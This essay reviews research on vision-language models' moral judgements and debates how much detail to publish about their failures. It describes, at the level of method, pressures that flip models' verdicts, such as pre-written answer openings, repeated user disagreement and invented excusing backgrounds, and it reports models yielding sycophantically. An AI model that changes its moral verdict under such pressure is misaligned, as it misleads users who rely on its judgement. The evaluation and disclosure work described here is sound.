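# Publishing the moral failures of vision-language models: help for designers or a guide for misusers

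## Vision-language models, moral judgement and dual use

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. *Moralise* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists driving, medical diagnosis and education among the uses of VLMs. Some of these uses involve how people treat one another, so several research groups have tested whether VLMs judge the behaviour in a picture as people would. Their papers list the failures by moral topic, model and the kind of pressure that changes the answer. A published, organised account of this kind is a catalogue of failure modes, which are recurring ways a system goes wrong.

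A catalogue of moral failures can help an engineer repair a model, but it could also help someone who wants the model to approve of something it should not. Which effect is larger depends a good deal on what the tests measure and how much of them researchers publish. The same factors affect whether researchers can fairly claim that their papers contain no usable instructions for an attack.

### From image to answer

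Most current VLMs join three parts, according to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making these models cheaper to run: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder turns small patches of the image into lists of numbers. The projector converts those lists into the form in which the language model represents words. As the survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes, the language model then receives the converted patches and the words of the question together, as tokens (the units, often fragments of words, in which it reads and writes). It processes all of them in one pass and writes its answer one token at a time. With v for the image tokens, t for the text tokens and y₁, y₂, y₃ for the tokens of the answer, the probability of an answer is

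P(answer | v, t) = P(y₁ | v, t) × P(y₂ | v, t, y₁) × P(y₃ | v, t, y₁, y₂) × …

The probability of each token in a vision-language model's answer depends on everything before it. The model's moral "verdict" is therefore just the option it outputs given the image, the question, any earlier conversation and any part of the answer already written. Changing any of these can change the verdict, and researchers have tried changing each of them.

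Image tokens often far outnumber text tokens, sometimes by a factor of 20 according to *AdaptVision* (2025), but this doesn't necessarily give the image more influence. Lin and colleagues found that models judged more accurately when the text conveyed the wrongdoing than when only the picture did.

Who holds the model also matters. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers fixed in training; the moral-judgement papers mostly use the term "open-source". A proprietary model stays on its maker's servers, and outsiders send it questions through an interface. Its maker can alter it for all users at once, whereas nobody can recall or repair downloaded copies of an open-weight model. People who run their own copy can also see more of its workings. In *MM-MoralBench*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) estimated how likely a model was to choose each option by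 asking it five times, partly because some proprietary interfaces do not reveal the probabilities.

### The moral judgement task

In a moral judgement task, researchers give the model an image, usually with some text, and ask it to choose between "morally wrong" and "not morally wrong". They compare its choices with human labels, and the share that match is the model's accuracy. If half the cases are labelled "morally wrong", guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%.

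The sources of the cases and labels vary. Lin and colleagues gathered 2,481 pairs of real images and text from the web. Their annotators, graduate students in fields related to machine learning, decided the labels by majority vote. Yan and colleagues began with 116 short descriptions of wrongdoing from a standard psychological test set, had a language model write ten variants of each, and used an image generator to draw the scenes, with a speech bubble for the main character. Each wrong scene has an acceptable version in which only the words in the bubble differ, so condemning every scene gives a model no advantage.

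An "error" in these tests is an answer that differs from such a label, which does not prove that the answer is morally wrong. Accuracy also depends heavily on the test set. InternVL3-38B, an open-weight model, scored 87.9% on the judgement task of Lin and colleagues and 66.5% on that of Yan and colleagues.

The forced choice itself affects the verdict. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) presented everyday conflicts to four language models, in text only, and varied where the instructions appeared, whether the explanation came before the verdict, and whether the models had fixed options. Only 35.7% of the pairings of model and case produced the same verdict under all three formats. A two-option result therefore may not predict what the same model would write in free conversation.

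Some tests also include the harder task of naming which moral topic, from a set drawn from psychology, the behaviour violates. In the results of Lin and colleagues, the average for proprietary models falls from 88.3% on the moral verdict alone to 66.6% on naming a correct topic. For open-weight models, it falls from 83.6% to 42.6%.

### Two schemes for sorting the cases

According to Moral Foundations Theory, human moral intuitions rest on a small set of evolved concerns. Yan and colleagues use six: Care (kindness and nurture), Fairness (justice and rights), Loyalty (self-sacrifice for one's group), Authority (respect for hierarchy and tradition), Sanctity (purity and self-discipline) and Liberty (resistance to oppression). Care and Fairness are "individualizing" foundations, which protect individuals, while foundations such as Loyalty and Sanctity are "binding", which means they hold groups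 together. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use an older version of the theory that has five foundations, without Liberty, and they call Sanctity "Purity".

The psychologist Elliot Turiel drew the lines elsewhere. In the summary that Lin and colleagues give, he separated moral matters (justice, rights, welfare) from social conventions, which depend on context, and from personal preferences. Hitting someone is a moral violation; ignoring a dress code breaches a convention. Lin and colleagues adapt this into three domains with thirteen topics:

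- personal: integrity, sanctity
- interpersonal: care, harm, fairness, reciprocity, loyalty, discrimination
- societal: authority, justice, liberty, respect, responsibility

The adaptation changes Turiel's theory. Turiel argued that breaking a convention differs in kind from doing a moral wrong, but in this test cases from all three domains can be labelled "morally wrong". A model that classed a lapse of etiquette as merely bad manners would be consistent with Turiel's theory and could still be marked wrong. The two schemes also use shared names differently: Moral Foundations Theory treats sanctity as a group concern, while Lin and colleagues treat it as a personal one. A high failure rate on "sanctity" in one catalogue therefore may not carry over to another.

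### Accuracy and flip rate

Accuracy measures a model's performance on unaltered cases. To test whether its verdicts hold, researchers apply a perturbation, which changes the input or conversation but not the moral facts of the case. In *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write ŷ for the original verdict and ŷ_P for the verdict under perturbation P, and count a failure whenever ŷ_P ≠ ŷ. The flip rate is the share of cases with such a failure. If the perturbation is only a user disagreeing without new evidence, the failure is called moral sycophancy.

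It is easy to tell whether a perturbation changes the moral facts when it is a symbol in the corner of an image. It is harder when the perturbation is invented background that seems to excuse the behaviour, which Liu and colleagues also test, because a person who believed the background might reasonably change their judgement too.

Suppose a model judges 100 cases and gets 80 right, and 30 of its verdicts change under pressure. Its accuracy is 80% and its flip rate 30%. With only two options, every correct verdict that flips becomes an error and every error that flips becomes correct. If r of the 30 flips were correct to begin with, the number of correct verdicts afterwards is

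80 − r + (30 − r) = 110 − 2r.

The model made only 20 errors at the start, so r, the number of flips from correct verdicts, must be between 10 and 30. Accuracy under pressure can then be anything from 90% down to 50%.

| Correct verdicts that flip | Errors that flip | Flip rate | Accuracy afterwards | Error introduction rate | Error correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 30% | 50% | 37.5% | 0% |
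| 15 | 15 | 30% | 80% | 18.75% | 75% |
| 10 | 20 | 30% | 90% | 12.5% | 100% |

The last two columns are measures from Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*. The error introduction rate is the share of initially correct verdicts that turn wrong, and the error correction rate is the share of initially wrong verdicts that turn right. Across thirteen VLMs, the researchers found that a model's stability under disagreement was largely independent of its initial accuracy. On one of their two test sets, InternVL3.5-38B lost 61% of its correct verdicts and corrected 72% of its errors, so it usually yielded to disagreement whether its first verdict was right or wrong. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept nearly all their verdicts on that set, both correct and incorrect.

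A low flip rate does not show that a model judges well, since a model that answered "morally wrong" to everything would have a flip rate of zero. Training can also make a model more consistent without making it more accurate. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained and tested a small model on text alone, rewarding it for well-made moral arguments. After training, reversing the order of the options flipped 6.6% of its verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas, down from 14.3%, but its accuracy on a separate test about the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Giving the model four worked examples instead of this training cut the flip rate further, to 2.1%, but made it more likely to accept the user's framing, which it did in 29.0% of advice posts, up from 5.2%.

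Perfect stability is also ambiguous. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), three language models showed no violations in 27,000 reworded trials of a published insider-trading scenario. The models may have a firm disposition against insider trading, or training may have taught them to recognise that scenario and refuse. The rewordings kept the scenario's structure, so the results fit both explanations.

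A flip rate also needs a baseline. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva reran identical cases, the models' judgements changed 4% to 13% of the time. Trivial edits flipped 7.5% of judgements, which is mostly within that noise. Both Liu and colleagues and Rabby and colleagues remove the noise by turning off randomness in the model's output, but this may hide how much a deployed model varies, as Rabby and colleagues acknowledge.

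Papers also count flips differently. Rabby and colleagues count only changes between two definite verdicts. GPT-4o gave no definite verdict on 22% of images in one set at first and on 45% after the user disagreed, so its flip rate of 2.5% there leaves out many changes from a definite verdict to none. Liu and colleagues define flips as changes in either direction, but judging by their figures, they seem to have counted only correct verdicts that turned wrong. On each of the thirteen topics, the flip rate of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, under repeated disagreement is within two points of the accuracy that Lin and colleagues measured for it. If that reading is right, a model's flip rate cannot exceed its accuracy, so more accurate models can have higher flip rates than less accurate ones.

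### Dual use and the readers of a catalogue

Knowledge or a tool has dual use when it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their note on risks that people could misuse the failure modes they study to manipulate deployed models. A table of flip rates by topic shows where the model's judgement changes most easily, which can help an engineer decide where to add training examples but can also help someone manipulate the model.

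Research on the moral failures of vision-language models has five main kinds of reader. Model makers can retrain the system. Firms that deploy someone else's model often cannot, but they can choose a different one, add checks or avoid using it for certain decisions. Regulators want to know whether a maker's assurances are true. Other researchers need to repeat the test and find its mistakes. Misusers want a model to approve, assist or overlook what it should not, for example to get a picture of bullying past an automated moderator. These groups are harder to separate when a model is open-weight, because researchers, firms and misusers can all download and use the same model.

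### Six levels of published detail

"Publishing the failures" can mean very different things. Six levels of detail cover the range:

1. Overall score. A single figure, such as the average flip rate of 40.3% that Liu and colleagues report for 23 VLMs.
2. Breakdown by topic and model. The same authors give a rate for each of 23 models on each of thirteen topics under each of five perturbations, 1,495 figures in all.
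3. Description of the method. Enough for a reader to understand what kind of change the testers made, without the words they used.
4. Exact wording. The sentences the testers gave the model, which both Liu and colleagues and Rabby and colleagues print in their appendices.
5. Data and code. The test cases themselves, and sometimes the programs that run them; Lin and colleagues and Yan and colleagues have put their test sets online.
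6. A generator that produces new cases.

These levels serve different readers. A firm choosing between two models needs only the breakdown, while a researcher checking the result needs the wording and usually the data. A model maker may want the generator, since a model trained on a fixed set of cases may learn little beyond those cases. How much each level helps a misuser depends on what that person could already do or easily find out.

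Yang and colleagues provide the clearest example of the sixth level. Their program builds a dilemma from templates, varies one feature at a time (how many people are at risk, who they are, whether the person deciding stands to gain) and renders the scene as an image. They used it to make 84,240 samples, and the code and data are online. All of the samples are variations on 23 basic dilemmas, so they cover far fewer kinds of case than their number suggests.

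## What the published catalogues contain

Most of the published results come from six works. Lin and colleagues and Yan and colleagues built test sets that other groups now reuse. Liu and colleagues and Rabby and colleagues measured how often models' verdicts change under pressure. Yang and colleagues presented the same dilemmas in words and in pictures. In *MM-SCALE*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) had models compare several actions in one setting. The six works count different things as failures, so their percentages aren't interchangeable.

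### Two shared sets of cases

Lin and colleagues tested 19 models on real photographs covering thirteen moral topics. Yan and colleagues tested more than 20 models on generated images. Their set has 2,320 judgement cases and another 2,320 in which the model must classify the violation or choose a response to it. The models did worst on Sanctity.

Liu and colleagues chose Lin and colleagues' set of photographs partly because photographs resemble what a deployed model receives. But it is hard to change one morally relevant detail of a photograph without changing anything else. Generated scenes can be made in pairs that differ only in one such detail, though a model may treat drawings differently from photographs.

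Later studies reuse these cases, along with any mistakes in the labels. Two studies that agree on the weakest topic may agree partly because they used the same pictures. Papers also report different sizes for the photographic set: 2,481 pairs according to its makers, 2,566 according to Liu and colleagues, and 2,528 according to Rabby and colleagues. Liu and colleagues probably ran the original cases and misstated the total, because the percentages they give for each topic fit topic sizes that add up to 2,481.

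### Five kinds of pressure

Liu and colleagues published their study in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026. They tested 23 open-weight models from the Qwen, InternVL, LLaVA and Gemma families, each with roughly 2 to 38 billion parameters. Each verdict was a single letter. The study took about 200 hours on one graphics processor.

Three of the five perturbations act through text and two through the image. The rates below are averages over the thirteen topics.

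| Kind of pressure | Channel | Mean flip rate | Most stable model | Least stable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of the model's answer written in advance | text | 62.5% | InternVL3.5-14B, 4.9% | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 89.3% |
| Repeated disagreement from the user | text | 58.7% | InternVL3-38B, 13.8% | LLaVA-1.6-7B, 96.2% |
| Invented background, given as text | text | 43.1% | LLaVA-1.6-7B, 23.5% | InternVL3.5-14B, 63.4% |
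| The same background, written into the image | image | 25.5% | LLaVA-1.5-7B, 3.8% | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 37.5% |
| Symbol of approval or disapproval | image | 12.7% | LLaVA-1.6-7B, 0.6% | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 25.8% |

The headline flip rate of 40.3% gives all five kinds equal weight, so it depends on which kinds the study included. Without the pre-written answers, it would be about 35%. Averaging also hides variation within a single model. InternVL3.5-14B was the most stable of the 23 models when someone else had begun its answer and the least stable when it received an invented background. Its average flip rate was 26.8%, one of the lowest in the study, even though the invented background changed most of its verdicts.

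Pressure through text changed 55% of verdicts on average and pressure through images 19%. Most of the perturbations differ in content as well as channel, so that gap doesn't isolate the effect of the channel. The invented background does isolate it, because the same words appeared once in the prompt and once inside the picture. The flip rate was 43.1% in the prompt and 25.5% in the picture. Liu and colleagues suggest that models generally give more weight to language, and that some of the older ones process images too poorly for anything in the picture to affect them. The second explanation would account for why the small LLaVA models look so stable in the last two rows.

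The study did not measure the effect of edits with no moral meaning, so the 12.7% flip rate for symbols has no baseline. Some of these flips might have followed any small change to the image, just as trivial edits changed some judgements in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's text-only experiments.

If Liu and colleagues counted only correct verdicts that turned wrong, the 96.2% for LLaVA-1.6-7B would mean that this small model from early 2024 started with an accuracy of at least 96.2%. That seems unlikely, because it is well above the average of the proprietary models that Lin and colleagues tested. Liu and colleagues may not have used the same counting rule for every model.

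### Topics, sizes and versions

Liu and colleagues conclude that verdicts on societal topics are the least stable, because those topics rest on abstract norms that need more interpretation. The differences are small, however. Under an invented background, the average flip rate was 40.7% for personal topics, 42.3% for interpersonal and 44.6% for societal. Unlike Lin and colleagues' grouping, these averages leave out loyalty and count authority as interpersonal. With Lin and colleagues' grouping, the societal domain still has the highest rate under all five kinds of pressure, but it leads the interpersonal domain by between 0.1 and 2.6 percentage points.

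Individual topics differ far more than domains do. Under an invented background, models flipped on 29.9% of harm cases and 52.7% of reciprocity cases, although both topics are interpersonal. Harm was the most stable topic under every kind of pressure. Justice, a societal topic, was the second most stable under an invented background, with models flipping on 33.6% of cases. The domain averages are therefore of little use to an engineer or a misuser.

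The study's abstract mentions a trade-off in which models that follow instructions better are easier to persuade. The evidence for this comes from comparing sizes within a family, and the families disagree:

- Qwen2.5-VL became less stable under repeated disagreement as it grew, from a flip rate of 70.7% at 3 billion parameters to 88.4% at 32 billion.
- InternVL3 became more stable, from 50.1% at 2 billion to 13.8% at 38 billion.
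- LLaVA-1.6 also became more stable, from 96.2% at 7 billion to 16.8% at 34 billion.
- Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 first improved and then got worse.

Size alone therefore predicts little, and newer versions were not reliably better. InternVL3.5 came out four months after InternVL3 but flipped more often under disagreement at all three sizes that can be compared directly.

### Disagreement on its own

Rabby and colleagues studied only one kind of pressure but included proprietary models. They showed each of thirteen models an image, asked for a verdict, and then sent a single message saying the verdict was wrong. They used 1,264 photographs from Lin and colleagues' set, without the captions, and 600 generated images from Yan and colleagues' set.

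Open-weight models changed an average of 33.5% of their verdicts on the photographs and 42.9% on the generated images, while proprietary models changed 7.3% and 16.4%. Much of the proprietary figure comes from one model, Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max, which changed 18.0% of its verdicts on the photographs and 47.8% on the generated images. The other four proprietary models, all from OpenAI or Google, averaged 4.7% and 8.6%. The open-weight Qwen3-VL-32B was also more stable than Qwen-VL-Max on the photographs, changing 10.9% of its verdicts. The results may therefore reflect how particular companies train their models more than whether the parameters are public.

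Two smaller experiments show that the results depend on the wording of the follow-up message and the content of the picture. In the first, which used only 130 photographs, the message suggested another view without asserting that the model was wrong. Three of four models never changed their verdict, and the fourth did so in 1.5% of cases. The second applied the firm disagreement to 100 everyday pictures with no particular moral content. Four models changed their verdict on 0% to 6% of these pictures, compared with up to 50.5% for the same models on the moral test sets. Rabby and colleagues take this as a sign that moral content makes models more sycophantic. Alternatively, the verdict may be easier to keep on the everyday pictures because nothing in them looks wrong.

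Rabby et al. and Liu et al. tested three of the same models under disagreement, using photographs from the same source, but their results conflict.

| Model | Flip rate, Liu and colleagues | Flip rate, Rabby and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 80.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.3% | 6.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 17.3% | 65.6% |

Liu and colleagues let the user disagree up to five times and included text with the pictures. The extra rounds could explain some of the higher rates for the two Qwen models, although most flips in Liu's study came in the first two rounds. They can't explain the result for InternVL3.5-38B, which flipped far more often after a single message. The wording of the disagreement also differed, and Rabby and colleagues asked for a one-line justification with the second verdict. Rabby's team ran their open-weight models on hardware with 30 gigabytes of memory. A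 model with 38 billion parameters needs about 76 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, so they probably used a compressed copy.

Whatever the cause, a firm choosing between these three models would pick InternVL3.5-38B based on one paper and reject it based on the other. Someone looking for the model whose judgments flip most easily would face the same uncertainty. A flip rate describes how a model responds to a particular way of asking, and it may not hold for another.

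After the disagreement, Qwen2-VL-2B answered "morally wrong" to all 600 generated images, so it flipped on exactly those it had first judged acceptable. These were 90% of the images labelled wrong and 56% of those labelled acceptable. Each label covers half the set, so about 33% of its first verdicts were correct, where guessing would give 50%. Rabby and colleagues note that most models scored below 50% on this set, but don't treat it as a warning sign. An accuracy so far below chance suggests a fault in the selection or the labels. Reversed labels would produce this pattern, but the published figures aren't enough to tell whether that happened. Flip rates don't depend on the labels, so the 42.9% and 16.4% remain valid, but nobody can be confident which flips on this set were improvements.

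### Separating sight from context

A picture usually contains more than a short description of the same event: faces, clothes, a setting. If a model judges the picture differently from the description, the cause could be this additional information or the fact that the information arrived as an image. Yang and colleagues designed their test, the Moral Dilemma Simulation (MDS), to tell the two apart. They gave each model every dilemma in three forms:

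1. Text: a short structured description.
2. Caption: the model first describes the picture in detail and copies out the writing in it, and then answers from those words without the picture.
3. Image: the picture itself, with the description of the dilemma written inside it.

In one part of the test, the model must say whether to act when acting saves some people and sacrifices others. Let r be the ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed, and let p(r) be the probability that the model chooses to act. The total difference between image and text then splits into two parts:

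p_image(r) − p_text(r) = [p_caption(r) − p_text(r)] + [p_image(r) − p_caption(r)]

The first bracket is the effect of extra context, since the caption adds detail but is still language. The second is the effect of seeing the image, since the caption and image should carry the same information.

Given text, LLaMA-3.2-90B, an open-weight model from Meta, chose to act with a probability of about 0.1 when acting would save one person and sacrifice ten, and about 0.6 when it would save ten and sacrifice one. For most models, captions gave much the same curve as text. Given the image, LLaMA's probability of acting stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 at every ratio of people saved to people sacrificed. Compared with text, the image raised the probability by at least 0.2 when acting would sacrifice ten to save one, and lowered it by at least 0.25 when acting would sacrifice one to save ten. These changes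 nearly cancel, so an average over all the ratios would have hidden most of the effect.

LLaVA-1.6-34B changed more. It almost never acted when given the dilemma as text and almost always acted when given it as an image, regardless of how many lives were at stake. Gemini 2.5 Flash weighed lives more consistently than the other models. Qwen3-VL-32B was more consistent than the 8-billion-parameter version.

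The form of the dilemma also changed the effect of personal gain. The prospect of gain multiplied LLaVA-1.6-34B's odds of acting by about 0.84 when the dilemma was presented in text and by about 1.58 when it was presented in images (log-odds effects of −0.17 and +0.46). The researchers also estimated how much each factor contributed to decisions in a version of the trolley problem, where diverting a runaway tram kills some people and saves others. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the share due to the characters' traits, such as race, gender and profession, rose from 58% with captions to 95% with images, while the share due to the number of lives fell from about 22% to under 5%.

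The caption form is an imperfect control because the model is instructed to set out the consequences and the moral conflict in the caption, so it has already worked through the dilemma in words before it answers. With the image, it must answer yes or no at once. Some of the apparent effect of seeing the image may therefore come from skipping that step. Text alone also produced sensible curves without that step, which counts against this explanation, but the short description had already laid out the conflict.

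Yang and colleagues checked that every model could copy the writing in the pictures with over 95% similarity, but a model that can copy a sentence when asked may still fail to use it when asked something else. They prefer an explanation from psychology, in which pictures trigger fast intuition and words trigger slow deliberation. Their measurements show that answers change with the form of the dilemma, but the results would look the same if the models were worse at using words presented as images.

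MDS also has no human labels to score models against. Ignoring the number of lives at stake is clearly a defect. A weaker preference for saving the young over the old is less clearly one, but Yang and colleagues count both among the ways images undermine moral reasoning.

### Several actions in one picture

Park and colleagues replaced the choice between right and wrong with a scale from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (acceptable). They generated 8,444 images and paired each with several written actions, 21,977 in all. Three people from the United States or the United Kingdom rated each action in its setting and said whether they had based their rating on the text, the image or both. The image played a part in four out of five cases.

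The main test uses pairs of actions that share an image and whose average human ratings differ by at least one point. A model earns a point for giving the higher rating to the action that people found more acceptable and half a point for a tie, so guessing gives 0.5. Six models, each tested with three styles of prompt, scored between 0.53 and 0.62. People scored 0.72 when the researchers checked each rater against the other two. Disagreement among the raters does not explain the gap between people and models, because when the researchers removed the actions on which raters disagreed most, people scored 0.80 and the best model 0.66.

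The same models did very well on a more common measure, NDCG@5, which scores ranked lists and gives most weight to the top places. All of them scored between 0.93 and 0.95, so a catalogue that published only this score would have reported almost no failures. This kind of score penalises mistakes only lightly on short lists. In its simplest form, it divides each item's rating by the logarithm (to base 2) of its position plus one, adds up the results and divides the sum by that of the ideal order. For two actions rated 4 and 3, the correct order gives 4 + 3/1.585 = 5.89 and the wrong order gives 3 + 4/1.585 = 5.52, so a completely wrong order still scores 5.52/5.89, or 0.94.

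The pairwise scores do not establish a ranking of the six models because their confidence intervals overlap heavily, and some include 0.5. The highest score, 0.615, belongs to Qwen3-VL-8B and the lowest, 0.531, to Claude Opus 4.7, a much more recent proprietary model from Anthropic. Both came from prompts that asked for written reasoning before the rating. Such prompts did not reliably improve scores, partly because they led several models to use fewer points on the scale, which produced more ties.

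Park and colleagues also had another model judge whether each explanation depended on the picture or only mentioned it. Where people had relied on the picture, between 54% and 79% of the models' explanations did not. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate, although it almost never invented visual details. These percentages are rough, because the judging model agreed with human checkers on only 71.5% of a sample of 200. A more direct test supports them. When the researchers blanked out the image, the rating often stayed the same even if the explanation had seemed to depend on it.

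These results are consistent with those of Yang and colleagues if models rely on written text where they have it and judge poorly where they don't. Pictures had too little influence in the study by Park and colleagues, which always gave the action as separate text, and a great deal in the image form of MDS, which has no separate text. The weaker effect of visual pressure in the study by Liu and colleagues fits the same explanation.

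### Which models the results describe

Many of the tested models are old by October 2026 standards. Among the open-weight models, Qwen3-VL replaced Qwen2.5-VL in October 2025, InternVL3.5 replaced InternVL3 in August 2025, and the two LLaVA versions date from late 2023 and early 2024. Rabby and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only Park and colleagues tested proprietary models from the past year, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released successors to all of these proprietary models, and none of the six works includes them.

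It is unclear how far the failures persist in successor models. The comparison of InternVL versions and the scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 give little reason to assume that newer models are free of them. The low flip rates of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro show that some makers had already reduced one of the failures, at least under the single form of disagreement that Rabby and colleagues used. The old figures for open-weight models still have some practical value because copies of those models remain in use.

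### What each work released

All six works publish overall scores, some breakdown of the results and a description of the method. They differ in how much else they release and in whether that material includes ways of changing a model's verdict. The second difference matters at least as much for misuse. The large data set from Park and colleagues consists of ordinary actions with human ratings and contains nothing designed to mislead a model. Rabby and colleagues released much less, but their material includes the exact message that made models change their verdicts.

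The line between printed wording and a generator is also less clear than the six levels suggest. Liu and colleagues had an open-weight model write the invented backgrounds, and their appendix includes the full instruction they gave it. A reader with that instruction and a copy of the model can produce backgrounds for new cases without the researchers' code.

| Work | Finest breakdown of results | Wording | Data and code | Ways of changing a verdict | Highest level |
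|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | model and topic | text of the cases | test set online | none | 5 |
| Yan and colleagues | model and moral foundation | text of the cases | test set online | none | 5 |
| Liu and colleagues | model, topic and kind of pressure | printed in full | code and scripts promised on publication | five kinds | 4, or 5 with the promised code |
| Rabby and colleagues | model and topic | printed in full | no release announced | disagreement | 4 |
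| Yang and colleagues | model, form of the dilemma and feature varied | printed in full | data and code on a project site | showing the dilemma as an image | 6 |
| Park and colleagues | model, style of prompt and source of evidence | prompts released with the model outputs | data set and code pages | none | 5 |

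## The case for publishing in full

The argument for publishing everything, down to the exact wording and the programs, starts with what designers, other researchers, firms and regulators need.

### Repair, checking and choice of model

A designer cannot repair a fault without knowing that it exists, and an overall score gives little indication of where the fault is. *REVAL* (2025), a broad evaluation of VLMs, reports results for 26 models on the three tasks in Yan and colleagues' test set: judging behaviour, classifying the violation and choosing a response. Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly better than GPT-4o at judging (73.1% to 71.0%) and clearly better at classifying (68.5% to 59.9%), but GPT-4o did far better at choosing a response (84.5% to 60.0%). GPT-4o therefore has the higher average over the three tasks, 71.8% to 67.2%. An engineer working on Gemini who saw only that average could not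 tell that the deficit came entirely from choosing a response.

Even a breakdown by task does not always show why a model failed. InternLM-XComposer-VL-7B, a small open-weight model, scored 7.9% at choosing a response, while most of the weaker models scored about 50%. It may have failed to answer in the required form, which would need a different fix from poor moral judgement, but only its raw answers would show whether that was the cause.

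Knowing when a model fails can also suggest how to fix it. Yang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash often refused to answer dilemmas given in words but almost never refused when the same dilemmas came as images. They infer that developers have concentrated safety training on language. This suggests adding more training on images, though developers may not act on it.

Other researchers can check a result only if they can rerun the test. Rabby and colleagues, for example, reported suspiciously low scores on generated images. Anyone with the list of images could quickly look for a fault in the selection or the labels, but the researchers have not announced a release.

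Yang and colleagues print the exact instructions they gave the models, so a reader can see that the caption form is a weak control. They also disclose that they ran LLaVA-1.6-34B and both Qwen3-VL models compressed to four bits per parameter. The full versions might behave differently, and someone who read only the headline findings would not know this.

A firm choosing a model needs more than a breakdown by topic, because tests can conflict, as the results for InternVL3.5-38B under disagreement show. With the wording of both tests, the firm can see which one resembles the messages its own users send, or run both on the model it plans to use. A regulator who wants to check a maker's assurances needs the same material. Incident reports are no substitute. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU AI Act provides for them in the case of high-risk systems, but the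 paper defines an incident as an event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. A catalogue can warn of a failure before it has any of these effects.

### The MDS impact statement

In their impact statement, Yang and colleagues present MDS as a diagnostic tool and expect people to use it to evaluate alignment methods, find failures before deployment and measure progress. They concede that it "could in principle be used to characterize or exploit model vulnerabilities", but expect its value to safety research to outweigh such use.

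The researchers state an "expectation" that releasing MDS will do more good than harm. The word is accurate, because the paper measures neither the benefit nor the harm. Its experiments record what models choose in dilemmas. They do not test whether a model trained with the help of MDS improves on cases outside it, or whether people who want a model to approve of wrongdoing succeed more often once they have MDS.

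The benefit in the statement is also to safety researchers, whereas the harm would fall on different people, the victims of misuse. And the statement is about the release as a whole, which includes the findings, the samples and the program that makes more samples. Suppose the findings did 10 units of good and 1 of harm, and the program added 2 of good and 4 of harm. The full release would do a net 7 units of good, so the statement would be true, but releasing the findings alone would do a net 9. The argument for staged release starts from this possibility.

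Longpre and colleagues make a similar claim about their system for reporting AI flaws. They believe its benefits outweigh its risks "when implemented with appropriate safeguards", and they at least name some safeguards: the person reporting a flaw decides who receives the report, and the system keeps no central store that an attacker could raid. But they too leave measuring the system's effects to future research.

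No one can measure the full benefit of a release in advance, because it depends on what readers do afterwards. Supporters of publication can, however, point to a field where people have argued about the same problem for decades.

### The precedent from computer security

In the early years of computing, people generally kept software flaws secret, according to a 2001 article in the archive of Information Security News, a mailing list. The alternative, full disclosure, means publishing all the details of a flaw. The security specialist Bruce Schneier defended it in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007). By his account, researchers at first reported flaws privately, and companies ignored them or threatened legal action. Researchers then announced flaws without the details, and companies called the flaws "theoretical". Companies began to repair flaws only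 once researchers published everything. Companies could similarly dismiss a moral flip rate published without the test cases.

Schneier argues that a flaw harms users much more than it harms the company that sold the software, so the company treats it mainly as a public relations problem. Secrecy solves that problem for the company, but users stay exposed to anyone who finds the flaw independently, and they can't judge their own risk or choose another product. eWeek's *To Tell or Not to Tell* describes a similar case outside computing. When the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way of defeating locks, locksmiths were angry, although they and criminals had known the method for decades and secrecy had mainly kept it from the locks' owners.

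The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker first, allows time for a repair and then publishes. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes how Google researchers did this with a flaw in ChatGPT, waiting 90 days before going public. Schneier considers coordinated disclosure a good idea but thinks it works only because companies know that publication will follow.

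Security also has a large public catalogue, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE). *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) reports that it grew from about 1,500 entries in 1999 to about 140,000 by August 2020. When US government rules require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, "known" usually means those with a CVE number. A CVE entry can therefore create a duty to repair, which no entry in a catalogue of moral failures does.

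Full disclosure has always had opponents. A column in Computerwoche argued that before publication perhaps fewer than a dozen people exploit a flaw, a number its author admitted was a guess, and that afterwards the whole world can. The 2001 article in Information Security News offers a way to compare the two positions. Plot the danger from a flaw against time, and the area under the curve is the total exposure, which both sides want to minimise:

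exposure = ∫ danger(t) dt

In an invented example, a secret flaw leads to 2 break-ins a month for three years, or 72 in all. Publishing the flaw leads to 30 break-ins in the first month, after which the maker issues a patch. If unpatched machines then suffer 1 break-in a month for the remaining 35 months, the total is 65, and publication is the better choice. At 3 a month the total is 135, and secrecy would have been better. The outcome depends on how quickly the maker issues a patch and how many owners install it.

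Repairs to open-weight models often don't reach the copies already in use, so the precedent of disclosing security flaws better supports publishing the failures of proprietary models, but Liu and colleagues tested only open-weight ones.

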